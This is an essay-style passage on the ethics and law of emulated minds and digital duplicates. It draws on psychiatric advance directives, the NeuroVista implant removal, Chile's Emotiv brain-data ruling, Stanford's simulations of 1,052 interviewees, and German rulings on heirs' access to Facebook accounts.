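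Academics are more divided than the respondents. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and found that 38 gave promoting autonomy as a reason for these directives, while 26 warned that they could reduce it. Fifteen questioned why a past self's wishes should override the present self's. Some critics invoked John Stuart Mill's view that a contract to become a slave is void because it uses freedom to give freedom away.

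### Three copies and a week

Suppose a man has his brain scanned without harm and signs an instruction to start three copies of his mind, run them for a week and delete them all. On day seven, two copies say they are ready to be deleted. The third has changed its mind and wants to live. It remembers signing the form, can explain what deletion means, and gives reasons for its choice.

Under ordinary medical rules, the third copy's refusal would prevail. *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*, by Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, compared eleven jurisdictions and found that in all of them an ordinary advance directive takes effect only when the person lacks decision-making capacity, meaning they cannot understand, weigh or express a view about the particular decision. If the copy can do all of this, the source's document does not take effect, just as it would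 not for a patient who is awake and talking. Dworkin's condition leads to the same result, because the copy has revoked the instruction while competent.

The operator might point to a self-binding clause in which the source wrote, "Ignore any copy that changes its mind." Psychiatric directives do include exceptions to the ordinary rule. In Victoria, Australia, they take effect on involuntary admission, and patients in Washington State can sometimes have theirs take effect without a finding of incapacity. But Washington's admission rule still protects a competent patient who refuses, and a copy's wish to live is not, by itself, a symptom of illness. Self-binding directives are also meant to return people to a state in which they can judge whether the directive was right and rewrite it, which a deleted copy could not do.

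The two willing copies' agreement on day seven matters far more than the form, but it would not satisfy Dutch euthanasia law, which also requires unbearable suffering. Germany recognises a broader right. As Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno explain, its constitutional court ruled in 2020 that people may end their own lives with help, whatever their motives, if they decide freely, know the alternatives and have a lasting wish to die. Killing someone at their request remains a crime there. A similar rule for emulations would give each copy the means to delete itself and forbid the operator to delete it. Someone independent would have to check that a copy that chose to continue would not be run in miserable conditions.

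If two copies agree to deletion, their agreement can't bind the third, just as two identical triplets can't consent to the death of their sibling. An advance directive has authority because it is the person's own earlier decision, and the copies share only the decisions made before the scan. If the first copy accepts deletion on day seven, that decision is not part of the third copy's past, even if each copy counts as a continuation of the source.

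The third copy could still name one of the others to represent it if it became unable to decide, much as Mrs Cornel authorised her husband and daughter to see that doctors took her directive seriously. A copy with the same memories up to the scan would probably know its values better than any relative. But after a year apart that knowledge would be out of date, and a copy that stood to gain money or computing power from the deletion would be a bad choice.

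If the source is still alive, he may insist that he never wanted a permanent double. Mrs Cornel's directive was needed because her earlier self could no longer speak, whereas the source would be a second competent person disagreeing with the copy. He may have good reasons to stop the copy from using his bank account or telling his secrets, but the operator could restrict those things without deleting it. He also could not make the two copies that are willing to be deleted keep running if he changed his mind.

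### When a copy cannot answer

A directive becomes useful when nobody can get a competent answer from the copy. The copy might be confused after a fault, or its processors might be active while it sends no intelligible message. Before relying on the directive, the operator should check whether the copy is lucid but its connection to its speaker is broken.

A damaged copy resembles Mrs Cornel most closely. If the source had written that a copy in constant terror, unable to recognise anyone, should be deleted, the Dutch conditions would be a reasonable starting point. Two assessors independent of the operator would confirm that the document covered this kind of damage and that the suffering was unbearable. An instruction to delete "failed copies" would be far too vague. The assessors would look for signs that the copy's life was better than the source had feared. They would also have to ask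 whether engineers could repair the copy, since a software fault, unlike advanced dementia, may be reversible.

A directive from the copy itself would be better than one from the source, who was guessing about a life he had never lived. The operator could ask each copy, soon after waking it, what should happen if it later lost the ability to decide. The source's directive would then apply only to copies that were never able to answer.

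A paused copy can't express a wish, so an operator who expected a refusal on day seven could pause all three copies on day six and announce that the directive now applied. The disciplinary board objected to the sedative in the coffee for a similar reason, since Arends had made a conversation impossible before trying to have one. An operator who causes a copy's incapacity and can reverse it should have to restart the copy and ask it. The directive should apply only if restarting is impossible, or if the copy would wake damaged or in severe pain.

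### Pausing compared with deleting

A pause stops the copy's experiences but keeps the state from which they could continue. Deletion, in the sense that matters to the copy, means erasing every record of that state. If the operator stops the third copy and keeps its day-seven file, the copy is paused, even if the operator records it as deleted. If the operator erases that file but keeps the original scan, somebody could start another copy that remembers the source's life but not the past week.

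Some people would regard that last outcome as the loss of a week's memories, especially since two other copies share the earlier ones. If psychological continuity with the source is what matters, deletion after seven days may be a small loss, but after ten years the file might hold memories of a marriage and a career. If each running copy is a separate individual, deletion would end a life even on the first day. Pausing the copy is the only option that doesn't require deciding which view is right.

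When there is real doubt about a copy's capacity or wishes, a short pause is safer than deletion, and it follows the review committee's advice to err on the side of caution when an act is irreversible. But a pause can still do harm. A copy paused for forty years would wake to find its friends old or dead and its knowledge useless, and it would have had no chance to object in the meantime. Forcing a pause on a competent copy that wants to keep running is more like detention than sleep.

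Washington's limits on psychiatric admission suggest how to control this. Any pause imposed on a copy could have a maximum length, perhaps the same 14 days, and an independent person could have the power to restart the copy. Before pausing it, the operator would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. If money were the problem, for example, running the copy at a tenth of its usual speed might use roughly a tenth of the computing each day while leaving it able to think and complain. A pause with no restart date and no money set aside for restarting the copy could turn into deletion without anyone deciding to delete it.

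## Brain implants and brain recordings taken or kept against the person's wishes

If an operator can't pay for the computers, it might stop running a copy. People with brain implants have already been in a similar position. By 2013 the American company NeuroVista had run out of money, and Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had to give up an implant she had come to regard as part of herself. In 2023, a Chilean court heard a man's complaint that a company was keeping recordings of his brain.

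### The NeuroVista trial

Fifteen Australians with treatment-resistant epilepsy received NeuroVista's implant in a trial to test whether it was safe and could predict seizures. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran leads through the neck to a unit below the collarbone. After a period of recording, researchers built an algorithm for each patient that recognised the brain activity preceding their seizures, and a handheld device then gave a warning.

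Leggett joined the two-year trial at 49, when she was having about three seizures a month and barely left the house. When warned of a seizure, she could take an anti-seizure drug in time, and she had none during the trial, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. She could drive and see people, and felt she was making better decisions.

Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the participants, and four felt more confident or more in control. One of them, Patient 6, said the device was "like an alien at first" but that later "it became me". Her words closely match those published elsewhere as Leggett's. Patient 3 had never really thought of herself as epileptic. Her device was "always beeping and always red", and she felt she had lost control, and she became depressed. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that Hannah Galvin, who joined at 22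 after seizures ended her hopes of a ballet career, also had a device that went off almost constantly.

In the six interviews, people who had agreed to the same operation ended up feeling very differently about it, which makes it hard for anyone to say beforehand how they would feel about removal. Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is.

### Whether removal breached Leggett's rights

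NeuroVista showed its results to investors, but they were wary of a product that required skull surgery. The implant's battery was designed to last only three years. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She was the last participant to have the implant removed, and her seizures came back.

The removal of Leggett's implant can count as forced even if nobody used physical force. A post on the BMJ's blog site explains that trial agreements don't usually provide for maintaining an implant after the trial, so patients may have to accept an operation they don't want because they have no workable alternative.

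In a 2023 case report, Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook argued that the removal may have violated Leggett's rights. They described her as a new person formed by the union of patient and device, whom the company had failed to preserve. They cited the right to physical and mental integrity in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a proposed "neuro-right" to the continuity of one's mental life. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, Ienca compared removing such a device without consent to taking an organ, and thought only medical necessity could justify it.

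This argument is legally weak because the Charter binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law, and this was an American company's trial in Australia. As a moral argument, it depends heavily on the claim that the device was part of her. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* supports that claim with the extended mind thesis, which holds that objects outside the brain can be part of the mind. If so, the right to mental integrity could protect the implant itself. But philosophers developed the thesis using notebooks as an example, so a court that accepted it would have to explain why a phone company may still cut off a customer who depends on their phone.

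Leggett's dependence on the device is a better basis for her claim. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that researchers owe implant volunteers more than usual because the surgery is invasive, the volunteers often have no other treatment left, and the trials demand a lot of work from them. These reasons could also apply to someone who saw the implant as just a useful gadget.

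The company might reply that participants knew the trial would end. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) accept that a person can validly agree, before the operation, to have the implant removed later. But they argue that this agreement is not enough once the person relies on the implant and feels it is part of them, because nobody could have known beforehand what losing it would be like. They would have researchers ask for consent again at that point, and treat leaving the study and giving up the device as separate decisions.

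An emulated person wouldn't need a theory of the extended mind to make Leggett's argument, because without the software that person wouldn't exist.

### Who keeps an implant working

In Britain, official guidance from 1983 makes an implant the patient's property once it is in the body, according to the British Orthopaedic Association (2024). Under that rule, Leggett wouldn't have needed to buy her implant, but she would still have needed a new battery and somebody to maintain the system. Second Sight, another American company, sold retinal implants that gave some blind people limited sight. When it ran into financial trouble and dropped the product, users kept their implants but lost repairs and updates from the company.

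Research guidelines include duties for the period after a trial. Under the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors and researchers must arrange in advance for participants to keep receiving a treatment that has helped them, if they still need it and it is reasonably safe. The researchers, a health system or a government may provide it, and an ethics committee can approve exceptions. *The ethics of explantation* quotes similar international guidelines that call for "continued access" to interventions of proven benefit. It also describes a proposal by the physician Joseph Fins that investigators and sponsors should be obliged to provide and pay for implanted participants' continuing care.

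In one trial of brain stimulation for depression, participants who had improved could keep their implants only if they paid or found a charitable donor. Most sponsors of brain-implant trials don't pay for removing the implant or for a rechargeable battery.

In the United States, ethics boards may approve a study that has no plan for care after it ends, and insurers may refuse to maintain an experimental device because they don't consider it medically necessary. The *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* explains that the participant may then have to pay. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that manufacturers can also stop making compatible parts or go out of business.

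The law is clearer about informing participants than about supporting them. Under EU rules, as van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe them, participants must understand the consequences of stopping, but a sponsor can meet that requirement without paying for any batteries. Explaining these consequences once may not be enough, because participants in brain stimulation studies can have trouble remembering what they were told about maintenance and removal. The guidance therefore recommends revisiting these decisions throughout a study.

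Developers disagree about how much blame a company deserves when support ends. One developer interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called it a grey area, because participants in first-in-human studies consent even though researchers repeatedly tell them they may not benefit. Another described the shock of a paralysed person who had trained for a long time to use a brain-controlled exoskeleton and had to stop when the trial ended.

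The grey-area defence has some force for implants, because a participant who loses one usually goes back to something like their earlier life, however bad. A copy has no earlier life to go back to, even if its source does.

### When a copy's operator becomes insolvent

If an operator runs out of money and shuts down its computers, the copy is paused as long as somebody keeps its latest state. It dies if the creditors wipe and sell the disks, or if nobody pays for storage.

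Creditors might also keep the file because it is valuable. Recordings from living brains are already becoming a valuable resource for research and product development, according to an OECD paper described in LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. A scan that could do skilled work would presumably be worth far more. So a copy could survive its operator's collapse and be restarted to work for a company that neither it nor its source had heard of.

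A promise of lifelong support would be of little use in either case, because an insolvent company may be unable to keep it. The money would have to be put out of creditors' reach before the first run, for example in a trust that paid to save the copy's state, store it and move it to another operator. The new operator would also need the right to use the software to run the copy. Leggett was willing to pay, but a patient can't maintain a device alone if the company's engineers have left.

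It is harder to decide how large the fund should be. Paying only for storage would prevent deletion but might leave the copy paused for centuries, while requiring enough money for an unlimited life could make the first experiment unaffordable. A regulator might reasonably decide that an operator shouldn't start a copy at all if it can fund only a few months of running and has no successor lined up. This rule is stricter than the one most implant sponsors follow, but not starting a copy takes nothing from that copy, while declining to run an implant trial leaves patients untreated.

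### Brain data in *Girardi v. Emotiv*

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, used Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, explain that to make full use of it he had to accept the terms of its maker, the San Francisco company Emotiv. These terms gave Emotiv a worldwide, irrevocable and perpetual licence over the recordings. He couldn't export his own data because he hadn't bought a "PRO" account. Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after users closed their accounts.

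Girardi argued that this exposed him to hacking, resale of his data and uses he had never agreed to. Emotiv replied that he had given express consent and could revoke it. It also said the research data were anonymous and encrypted, and so counted as statistics, not personal data, under Chilean law.

The Supreme Court of Chile ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023 and unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase the brain data the company had collected on him, according to Spichak (2025) in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*.

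The judges relied on a 2021 amendment to Article 19 of the constitution. It requires science and technology to respect people's "physical and psychological integrity", and requires legislators to take particular care to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* reports that Girardi, as a senator, had pushed for the amendment and brought in the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste to advise on the drafting.

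The court held that research requires informed consent to its specific purpose. Agreeing to terms as a customer doesn't imply that consent, and anonymising the data afterwards doesn't remove the need for it. Girardi had granted a perpetual licence and still had his recordings erased. This is almost the reverse of the American *Catalona* ruling on tissue samples, in which a signed gift remained binding even though the donors later wanted to move their samples elsewhere.

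Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues welcome the ruling but regret that the judges mixed privacy with psychological integrity and didn't specify which one protects brain data. A bill to define such data and set detailed limits remains stalled. According to *Neurorights*, a comparison of reforms in the global south, some scholars also doubt that Chile needed a new right, since existing rules on privacy, mental integrity and personal data might have been enough.

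### What UNESCO and the European advisers add

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Smedley (2025) reports that it stresses explicit consent and transparency, particularly where employers might use the technology to monitor staff. van Stuijvenberg and colleagues also cite it in support of adapting information to each participant and repeating it during a study. The Recommendation fits with the Chilean ruling, but UNESCO presents it as a framework to help countries write their own rules, so it does not give a patient like Leggett a company to sue. It could still influence later legislation. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out that UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

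The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on AI and neurotechnology in September 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* argues that protecting each individual's data is too narrow, because companies combine brain data with AI models, cloud services and devices in systems that may come to influence how people think. The group wants the law to protect conclusions drawn from brain data as well as the data. This would matter to someone in Girardi's position if a company had already trained a model on the recordings, since erasing the recordings wouldn't erase what the model had learned.

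The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural prostheses, but doesn't require anyone to pay for it. The group's five recommendations, as summarised in ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), don't address keeping implants working after their maker fails.

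### When the data are the person

The Chilean rule would work well for a stored scan. A company that bought the file from a bankrupt operator would need the scanned person's consent for its own purposes. Emotiv's anonymity defence would also fail on the facts, because a faithful emulation would know its own name and nobody could make it anonymous. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues suggest stronger protection for data about the brain's lasting structure than for data about passing activity, and a scan detailed enough to emulate someone would be an extreme case of structural data.

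Erasing the data behind a running copy could kill the copy. The data would contain the source's memories, so the source could plausibly claim it as personal data and ask for a deletion order like the one Girardi won. But the data would also be the copy's brain, so a court should restrict what the operator does with those memories instead of ordering deletion.

The copy would need privacy too. Girardi could stop the recording by taking off the headset, but an operator can't run a copy without recording its mental state at every step, so the copy can't refuse to be recorded and go on living. The operator would be allowed to process that state to keep the copy running, but would need the copy's separate consent before searching the state for memories, training a model on it or selling it to researchers.

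Girardi's complaint about exporting his data would matter even more to a copy than his request for deletion. A copy that couldn't export its own state couldn't leave a bad or failing operator. If the operator charged for export, as Emotiv did, a copy without money couldn't leave either.

Exporting a file normally leaves the original behind, so the old operator could start a second copy after the first had left. To protect against this, the departing copy would need a right to have the old file erased once someone had checked that the transfer worked and that nobody had run the file since.

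## AI simulations of living people

Emotiv held recordings of Girardi's brain, but they could not answer questions. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can draw on an ordinary conversation with a person to answer questions much as that person would. Researchers and companies already make digital duplicates of living people this way, so there are actual consent terms to examine.

### A thousand interviews

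The best-documented case is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study in which an AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults by voice for two hours each. The interviewer asked for their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing. Their answers averaged about 6,500 words.

The team built a simulation of each person, which it called an agent, without training the language model. When someone asked an agent a question, software gave the model that person's whole interview transcript and told it to answer as that person.

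To measure accuracy, the team gave participants the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and repeated it two weeks later. The agents matched 69 percent of the participants' first answers to 177 questions, where random guessing would match 27 percent. The participants themselves repeated only 81 percent of their answers. The study's headline result of 85 percent is the agents' figure divided by the participants', not the share of answers that the agents got right.

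As a control, the team built agents given only a person's age, race, gender and politics. These scored 0.71, so the interview added about 0.14 to the score achieved with demographics alone. Some of the agents' accuracy also came from predicting widely shared opinions. On one question about police hitting citizens, the agents matched 94 percent of answers, but their answers had almost no correlation with the participants' because they predicted the majority view without identifying who disagreed.

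The team also ran five social science experiments on both the participants and the agents. Both groups reproduced the same four results, but the agents exaggerated the size of the effect at least threefold in three of them.

Those figures came from GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model. In a revision from late 2026, Park and colleagues gave the same people's data to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The simulations matched 72.8 percent of the participants' survey answers, compared with 79.5 percent when the participants retook the survey themselves. The simulations were still too rational in games played for money, and the team does not claim that they can replace human respondents.

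### What the participants agreed to

A life story is hard to make anonymous, so the team spent more than six months working on consent with Stanford's ethics review board. The researchers replaced participants' names with pseudonyms but warned them that personal details might still leak. Participants learned that the researchers would use their data to build models of how they might behave, and that other researchers might use the data and the agents, only for academic purposes. The researchers also warned them that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and might infer more about them than was possible at the time. Participants received $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus small bonuses from the games.

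Participants in the Stanford study can withdraw at any time, even though the study is over. For 25 years after its completion, the university will honour requests to remove data "to the best of our ability". The youngest participants were 18, so they will lose that assurance in their forties, with perhaps half their lives left. Some time limit may be justified, since honouring a request requires keeping a record of whose file is whose. But the university could delete the interviews after 25 years unless the participant renewed consent, much as British clinics must do with frozen embryos after ten years.

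Under the original plan, outside academics who signed a usage agreement could see combined results for fixed questionnaires. To put new questions to individual agents, they would have to explain their project's purpose and possible harms, and get approval. Stanford would keep the transcripts and log how researchers used the system. By the time of the revision, the team was offering less access. Academics can apply for participants' questionnaire answers, without names, and for the simulations' answers to the same questions, but the team has not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them.

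In a side experiment with 100 of the participants, the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each interview transcript, and the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. A participant who withdrew a few embarrassing answers would therefore keep those facts private but barely weaken the agent.

### From Stanford to the market

Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of consumers. It raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI* (2026). The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's "agentic twins" to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims its simulations are 85 to 99 percent accurate and hopes eventually to model all eight billion people on Earth.

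The Next Web also reported that Simile interviewed 1,000 representative people for two hours each, then worked with the polling firm Gallup to add input from a few million more. The interviews closely resemble those in the Stanford study, whose participants agreed only to academic use. Park and colleagues state that nobody has used the Stanford interviews or simulations commercially and that nobody will. Either Simile ran a similar set of interviews of its own, or The Next Web confused the two. Either way, academic-only consent restricts the use of a participant's transcript, but not the use of the method it helped to test. On its home page, Simile advertises the Gallup panel and quotes satisfied customers, but doesn't mention what the people behind the simulations agreed to.

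Researchers have also moved from testing agents to using them. *Conditional Endorsement*, a paper from November 2026, lists simulations of a universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents and of attempts to reduce vaccine hesitancy. The paper also uses an OECD survey of adult skills to simulate how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. People who answered that survey probably didn't expect to inform a simulated opinion about AI policy. The Stanford revision cites sceptical work, including a 2026 paper that calls digital twins "funhouse mirrors" and a Pew Research Center report, subtitled "Not really", on whether AI can stand in for survey-takers.

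Some commercial simulations imitate groups rather than individuals. The research company Conveo sells recorded interviews to businesses and trains models to predict how groups of consumers will respond. Conveo promises in its *Research Participation Agreement* never to build a model from one participant's material alone or create an AI that presents itself as that participant. This protects people from impersonation and also means there is no individual model to delete if a participant later withdraws consent.

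### Five conditions for a digital duplicate

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" for digital duplicates, with five conditions they hoped people with very different moral views could accept. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* treats the conditions as a baseline checklist, and *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies them to Holocaust testimony. Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five is enough to make a duplicate permissible, so a duplicate that fails one is not necessarily wrong.

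The Stanford study's most demanding condition is informed consent, which must cover both making the duplicate and continuing to use it. The person should know who is copying them and why, and should be able to try the duplicate and veto its release. They must be able to withdraw at any time, and whoever runs the duplicate must ask for consent again before changing its form or use.

Participants in the Stanford study knew what the researchers were building and could leave. But the study did not include a step for them to try out their own agents, and they agreed to academic research in general, not to particular questions. Every agent also arguably changed form when the team replaced GPT-4o with a much stronger model. Danaher and Nyholm would want new consent for that change, whereas Stanford had promised to tell participants about significant changes that might affect their privacy.

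The duplicate must also have some positive value that people other than its maker could recognise. This condition rules out a duplicate made for fraud but very little else, and one made for a study of survey methods easily meets it.

Anyone who deals with a duplicate must know that it is one. A researcher who queries Stanford's agents knows this, but someone who reads about the results might not if a newspaper reported a simulated poll as though people had answered it.

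Danaher and Nyholm also require appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm, and they expect this to be the hardest condition to meet because digital files are so easy to copy. The Stanford team's worst case was that somebody would manipulate an agent into making defamatory statements and attribute them to the real person. Keeping the transcripts on the university's own systems is a sensible precaution, but it can't prevent inaccurate predictions. The 2024 agents predicted the survey answers of strong liberals noticeably better than those of conservatives, who therefore ran a greater risk of misrepresentation.

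The remaining condition is that nobody should use a duplicate where morality requires the real person to be present. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone too busy to talk to their spouse in the evenings who sends a duplicate instead. Testing a questionnaire on agents seems harmless by this standard, but public consultation is partly meant to let people object. A government that asked agents instead of the public about a cut in benefits might predict the public's reaction quite well, but it would still deny people the chance to be heard.

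The Stanford study does well overall but is weakest on consent to later changes. But its participants depend on the university to keep its promises, and Tech Policy Press argues that the five conditions must also be backed by enforceable legal rights and suitable data systems.

### The Singapore framework

Nyholm also helped write a framework that came out of an international expert meeting in Singapore on 4 and 5 September 2025. It appeared first as a preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025), and then in July 2026 as a journal article, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026). The framework's main recommendation is to treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts, not as a general-purpose technology.

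The framework has two tiers. The first, harm and proportionality, concerns whether the risks of a duplicate are reasonable given its purpose. The second consists of four values that support that judgement: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Their weight can vary with the use, so authenticity might matter more in a memorial than in a classroom exercise.

Under a plain consent rule, whether a duplicate is acceptable depends only on whether the person agreed to it. Under the Singapore framework, a duplicate could be unacceptable even if the person agreed. For example, a therapist might license a chatbot that imitates them, but the chatbot might manipulate vulnerable patients. The framework might also allow some duplicates of people who never agreed, such as one of a historical figure for use in schools.

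The term "information permission" suggests that a duplicate needs permission for the information that goes into it, and not only from the person it imitates. If a chatbot were made from a woman's emails, many of which quote her friends, her signature would satisfy a rule requiring her consent, but it couldn't give permission on her friends' behalf. Stanford's participants spent two hours talking about themselves and their families, but only the participants signed anything.

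This flexibility makes the framework less predictable and harder to enforce than the embryo rule in the Evans case. A company that judges whether its own product is proportionate will usually decide that it is. The framework therefore seems better suited to an ethics review board, which can reject a harmful project even when everyone has consented, than to a company's own lawyers.

### Why withdrawal often fails

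Both approaches rely on people being able to control what happens to their information later. In *Illusions of Control*, Binker Cosen (2026) studied the voice clones, video avatars and chatbots that ordinary customers make of themselves, and found that control gradually passes to the company. Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it, though companies often take the initial agreement seriously. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, requires a live recording of the customer giving consent.

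How well deletion works depends on where the person's data have gone. Stanford's main agents are easy to delete because each depends on a transcript in a separate file. If the university erases the file and its backups, nobody can run the agent again. A voice clone that a company trained on one customer is nearly as easy to delete. But when a company trains a shared model on thousands of customers, each person's data slightly adjust the weights, the numbers that the model uses to produce every answer. No weights belong to just one customer, so the only sure way to remove someone's data is to retrain the model without them.

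Companies that offer deletion typically promise to delete the customer's replica, and sometimes the files used to make it. Binker Cosen points out that companies don't always make clear whether those files have affected other models. Even the Stanford project has this problem on a small scale. The team trained two add-ons to another language model on participants' answers to compare them with its main agents, and removing one participant's answers from the add-ons would presumably require retraining them.

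Some customers face an all-or-nothing choice. A man who is losing his speech to a degenerative disease may depend on a clone of his own voice but not want the company to train other products on it. If the company doesn't let him opt out, he has to accept the training or give up the clone.

Customers also can't easily check whether a company has kept its promise. They can't inspect the weights, and a court will usually give them access to the company's systems only if their case survives an early motion to dismiss, which may require the evidence they are seeking.

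Participants who withdraw can't recall what a company has already passed on. When a participant withdraws, Conveo takes down the original recordings within 30 days and tells clients not to make new use of them. Clients may keep short excerpts already in their internal documents. Conveo keeps the trained weights and may also keep an anonymised version of the interview, which it can no longer link to the participant. The Chilean judges who ruled against Emotiv would not have accepted anonymisation as a substitute for consent, but Conveo does at least ask participants for consent first.

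Another weakness is that companies can change the terms of their contracts. A customer who has built their work around an avatar may later have to pay more or accept new restrictions, and usually can't move the avatar to a competitor. Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick write in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas* that existing law offers only fragmented guidance.

Companies could write better contracts. In its published agreement, Conveo promises that new terms will never expand what it may do with an interview someone has already given, and that any successor company must accept the main restrictions or delete the material. The agreement still has blanks in it, so it may be only a template, but both clauses would be useful in almost any contract for a brain scan.

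### From duplicates to emulations

Like a Stanford transcript, a stored scan would be a separate file, so an operator could delete it without retraining a shared model. The exception is research that uses many people's scans to refine general rules linking brain structure to function. Each source's scan would leave a trace in every emulation built with those rules, even if the source later withdrew it.

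Stanford's promise to keep participants informed is even more valuable for a brain scan. An archive might store a scan as a wiring diagram for thirty years, and better software could then make it possible to run the same file as a conscious mind. The source would need to be told and, following Danaher and Nyholm, agree again before anyone used the scan. A log like Stanford's, which records how researchers use the agents, would also be useful for scans, since a source can't object to a use they never hear about.

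The safeguards would need rethinking once a copy might have experiences, because both frameworks are designed to protect the source and the people who deal with the duplicate. Danaher and Nyholm mention "kill switches" as one possible way to control a duplicate. These are unobjectionable for a chatbot, but they would give the operator of an emulated person the power to kill that person. Their transparency rule could require an emulated person to disclose what it is in every conversation. The Singapore framework recommends treating a duplicate as a tool for one context, which would confine an emulated person to one job for its whole life.

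It may not be obvious when a duplicate has stopped being only a tool. In *From AI SIM to AI twinning*, Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026) prefer to place digital representations of people on a spectrum, so that regulators consider both what a system is now and what it may become. If a company kept improving a duplicate until there was serious reason to think it had experiences, the source's original consent would no longer be enough.

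Duplicates might also help with renewing consent after the source has died, a problem already seen with stored tissue and embryos. An operator could ask a duplicate of the source whether to run the scan. The Stanford results suggest caution. When asked whether the law should let doctors end an incurable patient's life on request, the 2024 agents matched 74 percent of participants' answers, so they were wrong about roughly one person in four on a question fairly close to whether to start or delete a copy. Newer models may do better, but an operator who wanted a yes could keep rephrasing the question, as it could with a copy. An independent representative could reasonably consult a duplicate as one piece of evidence, alongside letters and relatives, provided the operator played no part in building it.

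## Accounts, data and likeness after death

Much of the evidence about what a dead person wanted is in their email and social media accounts. In Germany the heirs can normally read it because of a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) about a 15-year-old girl's Facebook messages.

### The inherited Facebook account

The girl had joined Facebook at 14 with her parents' permission. In December 2012 a train hit and killed her at an underground station, in circumstances that remain unclear. Her parents wanted to know whether she had been thinking about suicide, and they needed to defend themselves against the train driver's claim for damages. Her mother tried to log in with the girl's password, but Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page after someone reported the death. Friends could still see what the girl had shared with them, but only Facebook could open her private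 messages.

A Berlin court ordered Facebook to give the parents access to their daughter's account, and an appeal court reversed the order. The BGH restored it, mainly by applying ordinary contract law. Heirs in Germany take over a dead person's whole estate, including their contracts, so the parents had become Facebook's customers in their daughter's place. The BGH's *Digitaler Nachlass* (2018) explains that a contract can prevent heirs from inheriting it, but that Facebook's terms didn't. The memorial rules appeared only in the website's help section, so they had never become part of the contract. The judges would have struck them down anyway, because they left the heirs with a contract but no access and created a "data graveyard" that only Facebook could enter.

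Some contracts are too personal to inherit, and the judges gave a patient's contract with a doctor as an example. But Facebook provides the same technical service to every user. What users write may be very personal, but heirs also inherit diaries and letters, which are just as personal.

Facebook also relied on privacy. German law lets close relatives go to court to protect a dead person's dignity and reputation, but the judges held that this protection doesn't keep private papers from the heirs. They also thought the girl's friends had taken the risk everyone takes when sending a message. A sender addresses an account without knowing who will log in to it, and the recipient might show the message to somebody or die. Telecommunications secrecy forbids disclosure to outsiders, but the parents no longer counted as outsiders once they were heirs.

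The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, didn't help Facebook either. It doesn't apply to dead people's data, as ForeignAffairs.co.nz's *Germany* (2018) notes in summarising the ruling. It did protect the friends, who were still alive, but it allows a company to process data when a contract or someone's legitimate interests require it, and the parents' reasons qualified.

Facebook then sent the parents a USB stick with a 14,000-page PDF. In 2020 the BGH ruled that this was not enough. According to Henrich (2020), in *Federal Supreme Court*, the parents had to be able to use the account as their daughter had, except that they could not post or write from it.

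An appeal court in Oldenburg removed that exception in December 2024, holding that heirs may write from an account as well as read it, unless the dead person expressly ruled this out. The case concerned the winner of a casting show who died in 2019. His widow kept using his Instagram account until Meta locked it in 2022. The judges relied on the BGH's argument that the company only supplies a technical platform. Meta apparently didn't appeal, according to Noerr's *"Unrestricted active and continued use" of social media accounts by heirs* (2025).

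### Giving the dead person the first say

American law starts from what the account holder chose. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is a model law that US states can adopt. It covers executors and others who manage a person's affairs, but it doesn't give relatives access just because they are relatives.

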